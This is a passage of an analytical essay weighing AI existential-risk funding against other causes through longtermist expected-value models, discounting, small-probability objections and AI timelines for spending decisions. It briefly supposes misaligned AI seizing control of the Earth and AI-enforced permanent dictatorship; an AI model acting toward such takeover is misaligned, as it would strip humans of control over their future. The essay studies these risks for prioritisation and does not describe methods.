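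Dividing by *M* assumes that malaria nets help only the people they save. If nets also greatly benefit later generations, the threshold falls by less.

### Greaves and MacAskill's argument

The best-known argument for a very large *M* is *The case for strong longtermism*, by the philosophers Greaves and MacAskill (2021). Strong longtermism is the view that the most important feature of our actions today is their effect on the far future, here meaning everything more than about a century away.

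Greaves and MacAskill compare AI safety with malaria nets, which they take to save a life for about $4,000, or 0.025 lives per $100. They think even a very cautious estimate would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at least as bad as extinction at 0.1% over the coming century. They also estimate that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes. The absolute reduction in risk is

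0.1% × 1% = 0.001%, or one in 100,000.

Each $100 buys a ten-millionth of that reduction. Multiplying by the number of people at stake gives the good that $100 does. The last row, which is not in their paper, applies the same figures to living people only:

| People at stake | Lives saved per $100 on AI | Compared with malaria nets |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ (main estimate) | 1 trillion | 40 trillion times as good |
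| 10¹⁸ (low estimate) | 1 million | 40 million times as good |
| 10¹⁴ (restricted estimate) | 100 | 4,000 times as good |
| 8 billion (living people) | 0.008 | a third as good |

On these cautious figures for AI, spending on nets does more good than spending on AI risk if future people don't count, but spending on AI risk does thousands of times more good if they do. The comparison depends far more on the size of the future than on the figures for AI. On the restricted estimate, spending on AI risk would do 240 times as much good as spending on nets even if $1 billion removed only 0.06% of the risk, one of the lower guesses in the last section.

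That estimate assumes 10 billion lives per century for a million years, roughly the lifespan of a typical mammal species, and leaves out space settlement and conscious machines. The higher estimates include these possibilities. Greaves and MacAskill use a figure of 10³⁶ lives for a civilisation that spreads across the Milky Way, so even a 0.01% chance of such a civilisation adds 10³² lives to the expected total.

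Greaves and MacAskill also give figures that would reverse their conclusion. If there were 10¹⁴ future people, the risk from AI were 0.001%, and spending $1 billion removed only 0.001% of that risk, then $100 would save 0.001 lives, fewer than the same amount spent on bed nets. They consider this combination of figures unreasonable but accept that others disagree.

The restricted estimate of 10¹⁴ future people assumes that humanity can expect to survive another 10,000 centuries, which requires the risk of extinction to average about 0.01% per century. That is Ord's estimate for natural risks alone, such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. If the risk stayed at his overall figure of one in six per century, humanity could expect to survive only about five more centuries. Someone who combines Ord's one in six with 10¹⁴ future people is therefore assuming that the danger will almost disappear.

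### Why a higher risk may not strengthen the case

It seems obvious that reducing a risk is worth more when the risk is high. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, and again in *High risk, low reward* (2023), showed that this can be false once future generations count. He used a simple model, due to Ord, in which every century of human survival has the same value *v* and carries the same risk *r*, and a catastrophe ends everything. The result takes three steps:

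1. If humanity gets through this century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is *v* + (1 − *r*)*v* + (1 − *r*)²*v* + …, which adds up to *v*/*r*.
2. Removing a fraction *f* of this century's risk raises the chance of getting through it by *f* × *r*.
3. The gain is therefore *f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*.

If later centuries are as dangerous as this one, the value of cutting this century's risk by a given proportion doesn't depend on how high the risk is. When the risk is higher, the same proportional cut reduces the chance of catastrophe this century by more, but the people it saves can expect a shorter future. The first two rows below show the effect of removing a tenth of this century's risk in this case. In the last two rows, the risk falls to 0.1% per century from the next century onwards.

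| Risk this century | Risk in each later century | Rise in chance of survival | Value of surviving | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 6 | 1 in 6 | 1.67 points | 6*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1% | 1% | 0.1 points | 100*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1 in 6 | 0.1% | 1.67 points | 1,000*v* | 16.7*v* |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0.1 points | 1,000*v* | 1*v* |

A high probability of existential catastrophe this century increases the gain from reducing that risk only if later centuries are much safer. The idea that they will be is called the time of perils hypothesis.

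Thorstad's result rules out astronomical benefits in a world of constant risk, but reducing the risk could still be a good use of money. If a century is worth about as much as the present generation, a programme that removes 0.1% of the risk is worth 0.001*v*, or 8 million lives. If it costs $1 billion, that is $125 per life, 40 times better than malaria nets. The gain shrinks in proportion if AI accounts for only part of the total risk. When risk is constant, a donor comparing the programme with malaria nets needs to know only whether $1 billion would remove more than 0.0025% of the risk, not how probable catastrophe is. Thorstad accepts that the benefits to people alive today may be enough to justify some work on existential risk.

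He also tried changing the model to help the people he calls pessimists, who think the current risk is very high:

- If the programme removes a fixed number of percentage points rather than a share of the risk, a high risk makes it less valuable. Removing one point is worth 0.05*v* when the risk is 20% in every century and 0.5*v* when it is 2%.
- If each century is worth more than the last, because populations grow or people live better, reducing the risk is worth more, but mainly for optimists. With value growing as the square of the number of centuries, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 4.5*v* at a constant risk of 20% and nearly 50,000*v* at 0.2%.
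- If one action could cut the risk by a tenth in every century at once, it would still be worth only 0.56*v* at a constant risk of 20%.

The time of perils hypothesis is the change that helps pessimists most, but the danger also has to pass quickly. Suppose the risk is 20% per century until it falls to 0.1%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 16*v* if the dangerous period lasts two centuries, 2.8*v* if it lasts ten, and 0.1*v* if it lasts 50. (A draft of Thorstad's article gives 160 centuries of value in the first case, but its own formula and table give 16.)

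Thorstad compares this with a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day. Spending heavily on survival makes sense if the danger lasts a weekend. But if it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die whatever they do, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

### Would advanced AI end the danger?

Thorstad examined three reasons to expect such a fall in risk (growing wisdom, growing wealth and the settlement of space) and found none convincing. In a footnote, he set aside the reason most relevant here, that AI itself might end the danger.

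Part of the case is that the transition to advanced AI may happen only once. If people build systems more capable than themselves and keep control of them, or build systems that want what is good for people, the main danger from AI may be over. But this isn't enough by itself. Ord's one in six includes one in ten from AI, which leaves about one in 15 from everything else. If the AI risk vanished after this century and the rest stayed the same, surviving would be worth 15*v*. Removing a tenth of the AI risk would then be worth

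0.1 × 0.1 × 15*v* = 0.15*v*.

If AI also brought the other risks down to a total of 0.1% per century, the same work would be worth 10*v*. For the work to be worth that much, AI has to make people much safer from engineered pandemics, war and any new risks that follow. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, Rendall (2024) accepts that mitigating one risk at a time won't solve the problem and suspects that humanity needs "a real game-changer".

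AI could end the time of perils if it put one authority in control of the world. That authority could watch every laboratory and stop anyone from building a dangerous weapon. Greaves and MacAskill describe how an AI police force and army could prevent any rebellion, and how an AI ruler that can copy itself would never die. But their example is a dictator who uses AI to make an ideology permanent. A government stable enough to end the time of perils could also make a terrible society last for ever, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. The hypothesis therefore supports work on AI risk only if the outcome is both stable and good.

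Milder forms of cooperation would do less. Thorstad points out that a world government would represent only 20 times as many people as a country with 5% of the world's population, so it would have at most 20 times as much reason to reduce the risk. For India and China, which each have more than 15%, the increase would be less than sevenfold. Even a twentyfold increase is much smaller than pessimists need. (AI could still make a given amount of effort more effective.)

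Growing wealth could also reduce the risk. In a 2020 paper building on earlier work by Charles Jones, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that as people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they should spend more on safety. Under some conditions, the risk rises for a while and then falls towards zero. If AI made the world much richer and did much of the safety research, the risk could fall sooner.

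Thorstad has two main objections to the model. First, it treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas pessimists worry mostly about new technology. Safety research can itself create dangerous technology. For example, a system that can push asteroids away from Earth could also push them towards it. Second, the model assumes that people spend the right amount on safety, although each country would rather leave the cost to others. A commenter on the forum version of Thorstad's paper thought the crucial assumption was that safety research cuts risk quickly enough. AI would speed up that research, but also research on weapons.

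Settling other planets would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Thorstad doubts that a few colonists on Mars could stop a superintelligent machine that had already taken over the Earth. New risks could also appear. The philosopher Christian Tarsney observes in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* that the risks that worry people most today were mostly unimaginable 100 years ago. A technology that compresses a century of discoveries into a decade might introduce a century's worth of new dangers in that decade too.

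Nobody knows whether AI would make later centuries safe, but the longtermist case doesn't require confidence that it would. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% after this century and a 90% chance that it stays at one in six. The value of surviving is then

0.10 × 1,000*v* + 0.90 × 6*v* ≈ 105*v*,

and removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth about 1.8*v*, nearly 18 times as much as with no chance of a fall. For the donor, an *M* of 105 gives a break-even probability of 0.024%, a quarter of the low estimate for AI.

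In an online discussion of his paper, Thorstad conceded that even a one-in-a-million chance of a strong version of the hypothesis would, on many assumptions, make reducing the risk astronomically valuable. Those assumptions have to include people settling other star systems or creating vast numbers of digital minds, as well as staying safe. The Earth will stay habitable for about a billion years, or 10 million centuries, so a one-in-a-million chance of surviving them all at today's population adds only ten centuries to the expected future.

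Thorstad described his approach as "shedding zeroes". He hopes that several arguments will each reduce longtermism's figures, and doesn't expect any single argument to defeat longtermism.

### Does it matter if future people never exist?

*M* also depends on moral questions. According to total utilitarianism, which Greaves and MacAskill use for their main calculation, an extra good life makes the world better, so preventing trillions of good lives is an enormous loss. People who hold a person-affecting view disagree, because someone who never exists isn't worse off for it. *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley, 2021) says such people care about "making lives good but not about making good lives". On this view extinction is terrible for the people it kills, but the missing generations add nothing to the loss, so *M* is about 1 and the donor's threshold returns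 to 2.5%.

Greaves and MacAskill reply that AI can cause catastrophes in which the future is full of people or other conscious beings whose lives go badly. They think most plausible person-affecting views would count it as an improvement if the same number of beings had better lives.

This reply works only for some of the risk. Suppose a donor gives extinction a 4.5% chance and gives a 0.5% chance to a future where AI rules over a huge population whose lives are barely worth living. Suppose also that a good future would be worth 1,000 generations. On the total view, the expected loss is 5% × 1,000, or 50 generations. On a person-affecting view that still cares how future lives go, it is

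4.5% × 1 + 0.5% × 1,000 ≈ 5 generations.

The loss is ten times smaller, but it comes almost entirely from the less likely outcome. A donor with this view should therefore favour work that prevents permanent misrule over work that only prevents extinction. If the huge population would be mostly machines, the size of the loss also depends on whether machines can be conscious.

A donor who is unsure which view is right could weight them, for example by giving the total view a 10% chance. But *M* is so large on the total view that even a tiny weight can determine the donor's choice. Philosophers disagree about whether to treat doubts about morality the same way as doubts about facts.

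### Will the future be good?

The calculation so far assumes that *v* is positive. If each later century instead has a 75% chance of being worth *v* and a 25% chance of being worth −*v*, its average value is half of *v*, and *M* is roughly halved. If the chances are equal, future generations add nothing on average, and the donor's threshold returns to 2.5%. If a bad future is more likely than a good one, preventing extinction may do more harm than good, and the expected harm grows with the length of the future.

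People who give more weight to suffering than to happiness reach that point sooner. Greaves and MacAskill argue that they should still care about AI, because AI could determine how a long-lasting civilisation treats its members. Improving that civilisation is worthwhile even if it would still be bad overall.

*Better Futures*, by the research organisation Forethought, makes a related distinction between whether humanity survives and how well it does if it survives. If a surviving civilisation would achieve only a tenth of the value it could, *M* is a tenth of what an optimist would expect, but there is also much more to gain from improving the future. Forethought proposes work on preventing autocracy after AGI, governing space and the rights of AI systems. Such work could be a better use of AI funding than preventing extinction, and the probability of extinction is a poor guide to its value.

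### Discounting

A discount rate can reduce the value assigned to future generations even faster than a moral objection can. Economists often discount later benefits because people will probably be richer and an extra pound will matter less to them. That reasoning doesn't apply to lives, so discounting them requires pure time preference, the view that a benefit counts for less simply because it comes later.

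At a pure discount rate of 1% a year, an endless series of centuries as good as this one has only about the value of a single century, so *M* is close to 1 and the donor needs a probability of about 2.5%. At 0.1% a year, the future is worth about ten centuries, and the probability needed falls to about 0.25%. Greaves and MacAskill admit that even a modest pure discount rate would defeat their argument.

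Most moral philosophers reject pure time preference. Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley ask readers to choose between saving one person from torture in ten years and saving two people from torture in a hundred years. Saving the two seems clearly more important. Economists are more divided. In one survey of economists who study discounting, 38% agreed that the rate of pure time preference should be zero.

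A future benefit is also worth less if there may be nobody to enjoy it, whatever one thinks about time preference. Thorstad's model already allows for this, since a risk of one in six per century is equivalent to a discount rate of about 0.18% a year. Anyone who has reduced *M* to allow for later catastrophes would count them twice by also including them in a discount rate.

### Will the effects last?

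Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley compare the world to a golf ball on a windy green. Most pushes make no lasting difference because the wind soon moves the ball again, but a ball that falls into a hole stays there. Extinction is permanent in the same way, but humanity could survive one catastrophe and still be driven extinct by a later one.

Tarsney built a model to find out how long the effects of preventing a catastrophe would have to last to do more good than public health programmes. In the model, a charity has $1 million, which could buy about 10,000 years of healthy life through such programmes. If the charity reduces existential risk instead, the benefit continues until some event makes the original success irrelevant. For example, humanity might die out later anyway, or another intelligent species might have evolved and taken humanity's place if the catastrophe had wiped humanity out.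 A constant yearly chance of such an event reduces the value of the future just as a discount rate would.

Tarsney made a very pessimistic assumption about what the money achieves. If all of humanity worked on nothing else for a thousand years, he supposed, the chance of surviving that long would rise by one percentage point. The share that $1 million can buy is two in 100 trillion. On this basis, reducing the risk is the better use of the money if the yearly chance of a nullifying event is below these levels:

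| What happens after the year 3022 | Highest yearly chance | Equivalent to one event every |
|---|---|---|
| People settle space at a tenth of the speed of light | 0.0135% | 7,400 years |
| People stay on Earth | 0.0000012% | 83 million years |

The second condition is very hard to meet, but how hard depends on how much $1 million is assumed to reduce the risk. Greaves and MacAskill's figures for AI imply that it reduces this century's risk by one in 100 million, which is 500,000 times the reduction Tarsney assumes for the next thousand years. In another of Tarsney's examples, $1 million reduces the risk by one in 10 billion and future civilisation in the solar system is 100 times as valuable as today's. In that example, a yearly chance of up to 0.6% meets the condition.

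Tarsney's later catastrophes are the same as the later risk in Thorstad's model, so reducing *M* once for each would count the same risk twice. Tarsney adds the possibility that another civilisation would replace ours, and a way to judge efforts whose effects people could undo. Laws and values are easier to reverse than extinction. If a safety law would probably lapse within 50 years, its value depends mostly on whether it prevents a catastrophe in that time.

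Good intentions may also have the wrong effects. Greaves and MacAskill imagine longtermists in the Middle Ages, who might have tried to spread Christianity, perhaps by violence, and not realised how much more they could achieve by promoting science. They think it too pessimistic to say that AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed, but several people in the field are less sure, as the last section noted. A large *M* doesn't help settle this, because it multiplies the harm from a bad programme as much as the benefit from a good one.

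### Small risks and small contributions

Many people distrust arguments in which a tiny chance of an enormous benefit outweighs everything else. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger promises to use magic to give you a huge reward if you hand over your wallet. The promise is almost certainly false, but if the reward is large enough, handing over your wallet has a higher expected value than keeping it.

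Whether this is a fair objection to working on AI depends on which probability is small. If the risk of catastrophe is 1%, and $1 billion would remove 0.1% of it, the relevant figures are:

| Event | Probability |
|---|---|
| An AI catastrophe this century | 1 in 100 |
| The $1 billion programme prevents it | 1 in 100,000 |
| One donor's $10,000 share of the programme prevents it | 1 in 10 billion |

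A 1% risk is not tiny. Greaves and MacAskill point out that people wear helmets and seat belts to reduce a one-in-a-million risk of dying, about the risk of cycling 35 miles. The chance that the whole programme succeeds is ten times higher than that. Only the chance that a single donor makes the difference is far below the chances people normally act on.

The donor can reply that 100,000 people giving $10,000 each would pay for the whole programme. If each dismissed their contribution as too small to matter, together they would reject a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, and a government would think that chance worth considering. Greaves and MacAskill still think the objection is one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail, and they find it more troubling for individuals than for society.

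Philosophers disagree about whether it is ever rational to ignore a small probability altogether. Hayden Wilkinson defends following expected value however small the probability, while Bradley Monton thinks people may treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. Greaves and MacAskill give the example of choosing between saving 1,000 people for certain and a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble saves a million people on average, a thousand times as many, but it almost certainly saves no one and leaves the 1,000 to die.

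Refusing the gamble is natural but hard to defend consistently. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas imagine a long series of gambles, each with a slightly lower chance of success and a much bigger prize than the one before. If each chance is 99.9% of the previous one, the chance falls from certainty to one in a trillion in about 27,600 steps. At every step, the bigger prize seems well worth the slightly lower chance. Anyone who prefers the first option to the last must either reject one of these trades, no matter how large the prize, or have circular preferences.

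Ignoring tiny probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging, but Kosonen (2023) argues in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* that people who do so can still be longtermists. Rejecting extreme gambles is therefore not enough to show that AI risk deserves no special attention.

The small probabilities that make the most difference may be hidden inside *M*. Suppose there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that people settle space and, if they do, a one-in-a-thousand chance that their civilisation is extremely stable. Tarsney finds that, even on a pessimistic assumption about what $1 million can do, spending it on existential risk would then be at least 47 times as good as spending it on public health. But this result depends on a future that has a one-in-a-million chance of happening, and the chance that the money makes any difference is much smaller. Tarsney thinks the case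 for longtermism could depend on combined probabilities of around 10⁻¹⁸, although more optimistic assumptions would raise them to about one in 100 million.

A donor who distrusts such figures can leave out space settlement and digital minds. Even then, a 10% chance that the risk falls to 0.1% per century still gives an *M* of about 105.

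## Deciding how the arrival date affects what to fund now

Two donors who agree that AI carries a 5% risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 could still be right to fund different things if one expects transformative AI by 2035 and the other expects it in the 2070s. The break-even formulas give both donors the same answer because they contain no dates. But a programme that steers schoolchildren towards research careers would come too late on the first donor's timeline and in time on the second's. The second donor could also invest the money and wait. So the chance that transformative AI arrives within 30 years determines which work can still affect the outcome, as well as contributing to the size of the risk.

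### The case for waiting

Philip Trammell, an economist who studies when philanthropists should spend, argued for saving, which he calls patient philanthropy, in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020). Invested money grows, so $1,000 at 5% a year becomes about $130,000 in a century. Later donors also know more. Nobody in 1820 could have known to buy malaria nets, because nobody knew about germs. It would also be a coincidence if money could do the most good right now.

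Trammell made an exception for AI, agreeing that donors should spend a lot now if transformative AI is coming within about a decade. If it is further away, he found the answer ambiguous. AI could make savings worthless by causing a catastrophe or by making everyone so rich that there is little left for philanthropy to fund. It could also make savings more valuable by raising investment returns or giving donors better things to buy.

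For a simple comparison, suppose a fund can spend $1 million on AI safety now or invest it for 20 years at 5% above inflation. The investment grows to $2.65 million, but achieves nothing if AI arrives first. With a 10% chance of that, the saved money is worth

0.90 × $2.65 million = $2.39 million,

and with a 50% chance it is worth

0.50 × $2.65 million = $1.33 million.

Saving is the better choice in both cases. On these assumptions, the fund should spend now only if the chance that AI arrives first is above 62%, or just under 5% a year.

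The calculation assumes that a dollar will do as much good in 20 years as it does today. The next table relaxes that assumption in several ways, one at a time, and gives the value of the saved money compared with $1 million spent now.

| Assumption | 10% chance AI arrives first | 50% chance AI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| As above | $2.39 million | $1.33 million |
| Researchers' pay rises 2% a year above inflation | $1.61 million | $0.89 million |
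| AI that arrives early is twice as dangerous | $2.17 million | $0.88 million |
| Other funders triple their spending, with logarithmic returns | $0.80 million | $0.44 million |
| Better knowledge doubles the good each dollar does | $4.78 million | $2.65 million |

At 50%, quite small changes reverse the answer. At 10%, saving is still better unless the field becomes crowded, but crowding is likely. The number of people working on AI risk has grown about tenfold since 2022, and *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) argues for giving sooner because Anthropic's employees may soon have a lot of money to donate. But other donors' plans can also be a reason to wait. In *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, Trammell (2021) found that in the simplest cases patient funders should spend nothing early, because impatient funders will pay for the early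 work anyway.

The most important input is how the cost of reducing existential risk changes over time, but *A Simple Case for Patient Philanthropy* points out that nobody has a simple model or measurement of it.

### How much to spend each year

A fund can also spend part of its money each year and invest the rest. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* describes a toy model in which donors pool their money and decide once a decade how much to spend on research. They don't know when AGI will arrive or how much research it will take to make it safe. If they have done too little when it arrives, everyone dies. Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model, in which a funder buys both research and influence over AI developers. The models recommend spending these shares of the fund each year:

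| Median date for AGI | Toy model | Cook and Corlouer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 years away | 5% | 25–35% |
| 2050 | 3% | 5–15% |
| 100 years away | Nothing for 50 years, then about 1% | Not modelled |

In both models, the best spending rate is higher if AGI is closer, but the rates differ. One reason is that money left over after AGI arrives has value in the toy model, which favors holding some back. In an earlier version without this feature, the best plan was to spend a much larger share, and sometimes everything. In Cook and Corlouer's model, the only goal is to make AGI go well, so leftover money has no value.

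In Cook and Corlouer's model, the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. A fund too small to reach the steep part soon may do better to save until it can. In principle, this could justify planning for a late arrival even when an early one is more likely, but this is rarely the best strategy in the model.

The inputs to both models are guesses. Even in Cook and Corlouer's model, the best schedule is generally only 5% to 15% better than spending each year's investment returns and leaving the capital alone. Misjudging the risk by a factor of ten would be a much bigger mistake than choosing the simpler schedule. Saved money can also disappear if the funder collapses, a danger that neither model captures well. Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation as a crucial funder of AI safety, and FTX filed for bankruptcy less than three weeks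 after they published.

### Early work and late work

People can't save their working hours for later, but they can use them on things that make later work more productive. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord considered which kinds of work should come first. He thought people were "nearsighted" about distant dangers. Someone who spends ten years making a particular kind of AI safe may find that developers have abandoned it, that regulation mattered more, or that companies would have done the research anyway. Ord thought research on a specific risk could easily be worth less than a tenth as much if done too early.

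Other work is worth more when it comes early. An hour spent recruiting people could produce a hundred hours of later work. Training helps people throughout their careers, and correcting a movement's direction helps more before it has gone far the wrong way. Some research has to happen in sequence, so extra people at the end can't make up for a late start, though of these reasons, Ord was least sure how much this one mattered. He recommended building the field over the following decade and doing more research on specific risks afterwards, with some early research to learn whether the risk was real and to attract academics.

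That advice assumed that human-level AI was 25 to 35 years away. Twelve years have passed, and Ord's median date for transformative AI is now 2038. By his own argument, more of the effort should now go to direct work.

But Ord thinks people in AI safety may have moved too far in that direction. In *Broad Timelines* (2026), he gives the example of writing a book, which takes about five years to have much effect. He thinks there is a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive before then, so the book keeps 80% of the value it would otherwise have had. If a person's best option takes five to ten years to have its effect, he guesses it will still be their best option about half the time after they account for AI timelines. He once worried that AGI was too close for him to write *The Precipice*, but he now meets many people who say the book led them to work on these risks.

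A commenter on the forum version of *Broad Timelines* thought most people should still concentrate on early arrival. The commenter saw a 50% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within five years, and at those odds Ord's book would keep only half its value. They also argued that work aimed at an early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at a late arrival is less useful if AI comes early. That is a good reason to favour early-arrival work when two projects look equally promising, but it doesn't help someone whose best project is slow and several times better than the alternatives.

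The answer can also differ between money and labour. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note, compares a world where AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027 with one where this happens by the end of 2035. Forethought estimates that, if humanity avoids an AI takeover, the future is worth 30% to 50% more in the 2035 world, mainly because a small group is less likely to seize power. A researcher who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in that world should therefore concentrate on 2027 only if they could cut it by more than about 1.5 points there. (This assumes the two dates are equally likely.)

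Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers may well meet that condition, because they can start at once. Funders probably don't, because it would be hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well by the end of 2027. With more time, they could build organisations and perhaps pay for large numbers of AI researchers. Forethought thinks the most valuable period for work on improving the future if humanity keeps control, such as preventing AI-enabled coups, is more than ten years away.

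Some evidence suggests that people in the field set their priorities this way. The February 2026 survey of AI safety leaders asked whether people tackling existential risks should direct more or fewer resources to each problem "on the current margin". Those who expected AGI by 2032 leaned towards more resources for preventing a takeover by misaligned AI. Those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer, which pulled the overall average slightly towards fewer.

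The wording makes this result hard to interpret. One critic pointed out that some respondents may have imagined the whole field growing and voted for more of everything, while others may have assumed a fixed budget. "Fewer" could therefore mean that the work is a waste of money or only that something else is more neglected. Expected arrival dates may not fully explain the result, because the leaders who expected AGI sooner also tended to give higher estimates of existential risk.

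### Planning for the year with a 10% chance

Colbourn (2022), in *AGI x-risk timelines*, argued that the deadline for making AI safe should be the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving. People usually summarise a forecast by its median, the year by which the chance reaches 50%. If astronomers saw a 10% chance that aliens would land within 10 to 15 years, people would not plan as if they had until the median date.

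Planning around the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving, rather than a 50% chance, makes the date about 25 years earlier. The LEAP panel's median answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. If the chance rises in a straight line from zero in 2026, it reaches 10% in about 2032. The 50% year is about 2057.

Which year to plan for depends on how much worse it is to be late than early. Suppose that each year of being ready too soon wastes $1 million and each year of being late does $9 million of harm. Putting off the target date by a year saves $1 million if AI has not yet arrived and costs $9 million if it has. The two balance when the chance that it has arrived is 10%, since

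0.90 × $1 million = 0.10 × $9 million.

The right target would be the year by which transformative AI has a 1% chance of arriving if being late were 99 times as bad as being early, and the median year if both were equally bad. A ratio of nine to one looks low for an existential catastrophe, so Colbourn is right that the median is a poor deadline for essential precautions.

The year by which the chance of arrival reaches 10% is also harder to estimate. When Colbourn wrote that there was a growing consensus on a 10% chance within ten years, a commenter asked for evidence. The main support was Karnofsky's figure of more than 10% within 14 years, which Colbourn conceded might mean only 6% or 7% within ten. He said the difference would hardly change what he did.

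A more serious objection is that a very early deadline rules out some valuable work that takes longer. Suppose one project takes two years and removes 1% of the risk, while another takes ten years and removes 3%. If there is a 20% chance that AI arrives before the slower project finishes, that project still removes 2.4% of the risk on average. A donor who funded only projects that finish by the 10% year would choose the worse one. The 10% year is a sensible deadline for emergency precautions, but not for everything a donor might fund.

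*Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* partly answers this objection. Even unfinished research could be useful, because people could give it to AI systems to continue. This might save an unfinished theory, if the AI systems are competent and trustworthy researchers. It wouldn't help a student halfway through a doctorate or a sympathetic politician still in a junior office.

*AI Risk timelines* (2026) puts the 10% year at 2026 and doesn't expect anyone to solve the technical problem by then, so it treats that year as the deadline for a global treaty banning superintelligence. Delaying AI becomes more attractive if it may arrive before the research is done. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) guesses that each extra year of safety research would cut the risk from superintelligence by about one percentage point. If so, a delay is worthwhile as long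 as other dangers add less than one point of risk a year. Ord's estimates for everything except AI come to about one in 15 per century, or 0.07 points a year, so McAleese's guess could be more than ten times too high and a delay would still reduce the total risk. This requires the research to continue during the delay and countries to keep to the treaty.

### What changes between 10%, 50% and 90%

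The next table assumes that the yearly chance of arrival stays constant and that AI is equally dangerous whenever it comes. A project keeps its value only if it finishes before AI arrives.

| | 10% within 30 years | 50% within 30 years | 90% within 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within 20 years | 7% | 37% | 78% |
| Value of $1 saved for 20 years at 5% | $2.47 | $1.67 | $0.57 |
| Value kept by a three-year project | 99% | 93% | 79% |
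| Value kept by a ten-year project | 97% | 79% | 46% |

The arrival date matters most for the decision whether to save money or spend it now. If only investment returns count, saving is better than spending unless the probability of arrival within 30 years is at least about 77%. If researchers' pay rises 2% a year above inflation, that threshold falls to 58%. The LEAP panel's answers imply a probability of about 48% for AGI and perhaps 60% for transformative AI, so the arrival date alone doesn't currently settle whether to save. Expected growth in other people's spending is a stronger reason to give now than the arrival date.

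The choice between fast and slow projects changes less. At 10%, a ten-year project needs to be only about 2% better than a three-year one to be worth choosing. At 50% it has to be 18% better, and at 90% about 70% better. Many slow projects would meet even the 70% requirement, though a forecast that puts most of the probability in the next decade would require a larger advantage than the table suggests.

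Some decisions are the same in all three columns. Even if the chance of transformative AI within 30 years is only 10%, the chance within ten years is about 3%, so somebody should be doing direct research now. Skills and organisations that people can redirect to new problems are useful whenever AI arrives. It also makes sense to prepare to act on a short warning. In Cook and Corlouer's model, a funder who learns six months ahead that AGI is coming, and can spend a tenth of the fund in that time, does 36% better than one who gets no warning.

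## Comparing AI with other causes and testing the ranking

To come first, AI safety work has to beat not only malaria nets but also the best work on preventing nuclear war, preventing pandemics, and improving the lives of farmed animals. A donor could spend the same money on any of these.

### Nuclear war, pandemics and AI

In the 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters ranked the risks differently depending on how bad an outcome they were considering. Hadshar gives their median estimates alongside Ord's:

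| Source of the risk | Global catastrophe by 2100 (superforecasters) | Extinction by 2100 (superforecasters) | Existential catastrophe by 2120 (Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2.13% | 0.38% | 10% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 0.074% | 0.1% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 0.01% | 3.3% |

The superforecasters thought nuclear war was almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to kill everyone. Which risk ranks higher therefore depends on which outcome a donor wants to prevent.

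The ranking also depends on the date. For the period to 2030, the superforecasters put the risk of a global catastrophe at 0.5% from nuclear war and 0.01% from AI, and the risk of extinction at 0.001% from nuclear war and 0.0001% from AI. AI overtook nuclear war as an extinction risk only in their forecasts for 2050.

Ord and the superforecasters differ widely on how the risk from AI compares with the risks from nuclear war and engineered pathogens, although Hadshar writes that they agree on the ratios between the risks, but not on their size. Ord's estimates make AI 100 times as dangerous as nuclear war, while the superforecasters' make it five times as dangerous. For engineered pathogens, the superforecasters' ratio is the larger one, at 38 to 1 compared with Ord's 3 to 1. Less work went into the pathogen forecasts than the others. The funders worried about spreading dangerous information,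 so the organisers left pathogens out of the tournament and asked about them once, in a survey afterwards.

For a donor who counts only living people, nuclear war and AI come out close. Suppose that any global catastrophe short of extinction kills 10% of people, the minimum that qualifies. The superforecasters' figures then imply an expected loss of

- AI: 0.38% + (1.75% × 10%) ≈ 0.56% of humanity, or 44 million people;
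- nuclear war: 0.074% + (3.93% × 10%) ≈ 0.47% of humanity, or 37 million people.

If such catastrophes kill more than about 14% of people on average, nuclear war is the greater danger. A donor who cares mostly about future generations should give more weight to extinction, which AI is much more likely than nuclear war to cause.

### AI's share of the total risk

In the LEAP panel's more recent forecasts, AI accounts for a larger share of the risk of global catastrophe if AI progresses quickly. Forecasting Research Institute staff divided each expert's estimate for AI by that expert's estimate for all causes. The median share was 67% if progress by 2030 is rapid and about 30% if it is slow.

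In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and a 10% chance of one caused by AI, which leaves about five percentage points for everything else. In the slow scenario, AI's risk was 2% and its share of the total was 30%, which implies a total of about 7% and again leaves about five points. Both calculations are rough because they combine medians. Still, the experts' estimates of other risks seem to change little between the scenarios, and AI's share is higher in the rapid one because AI adds to the total risk.

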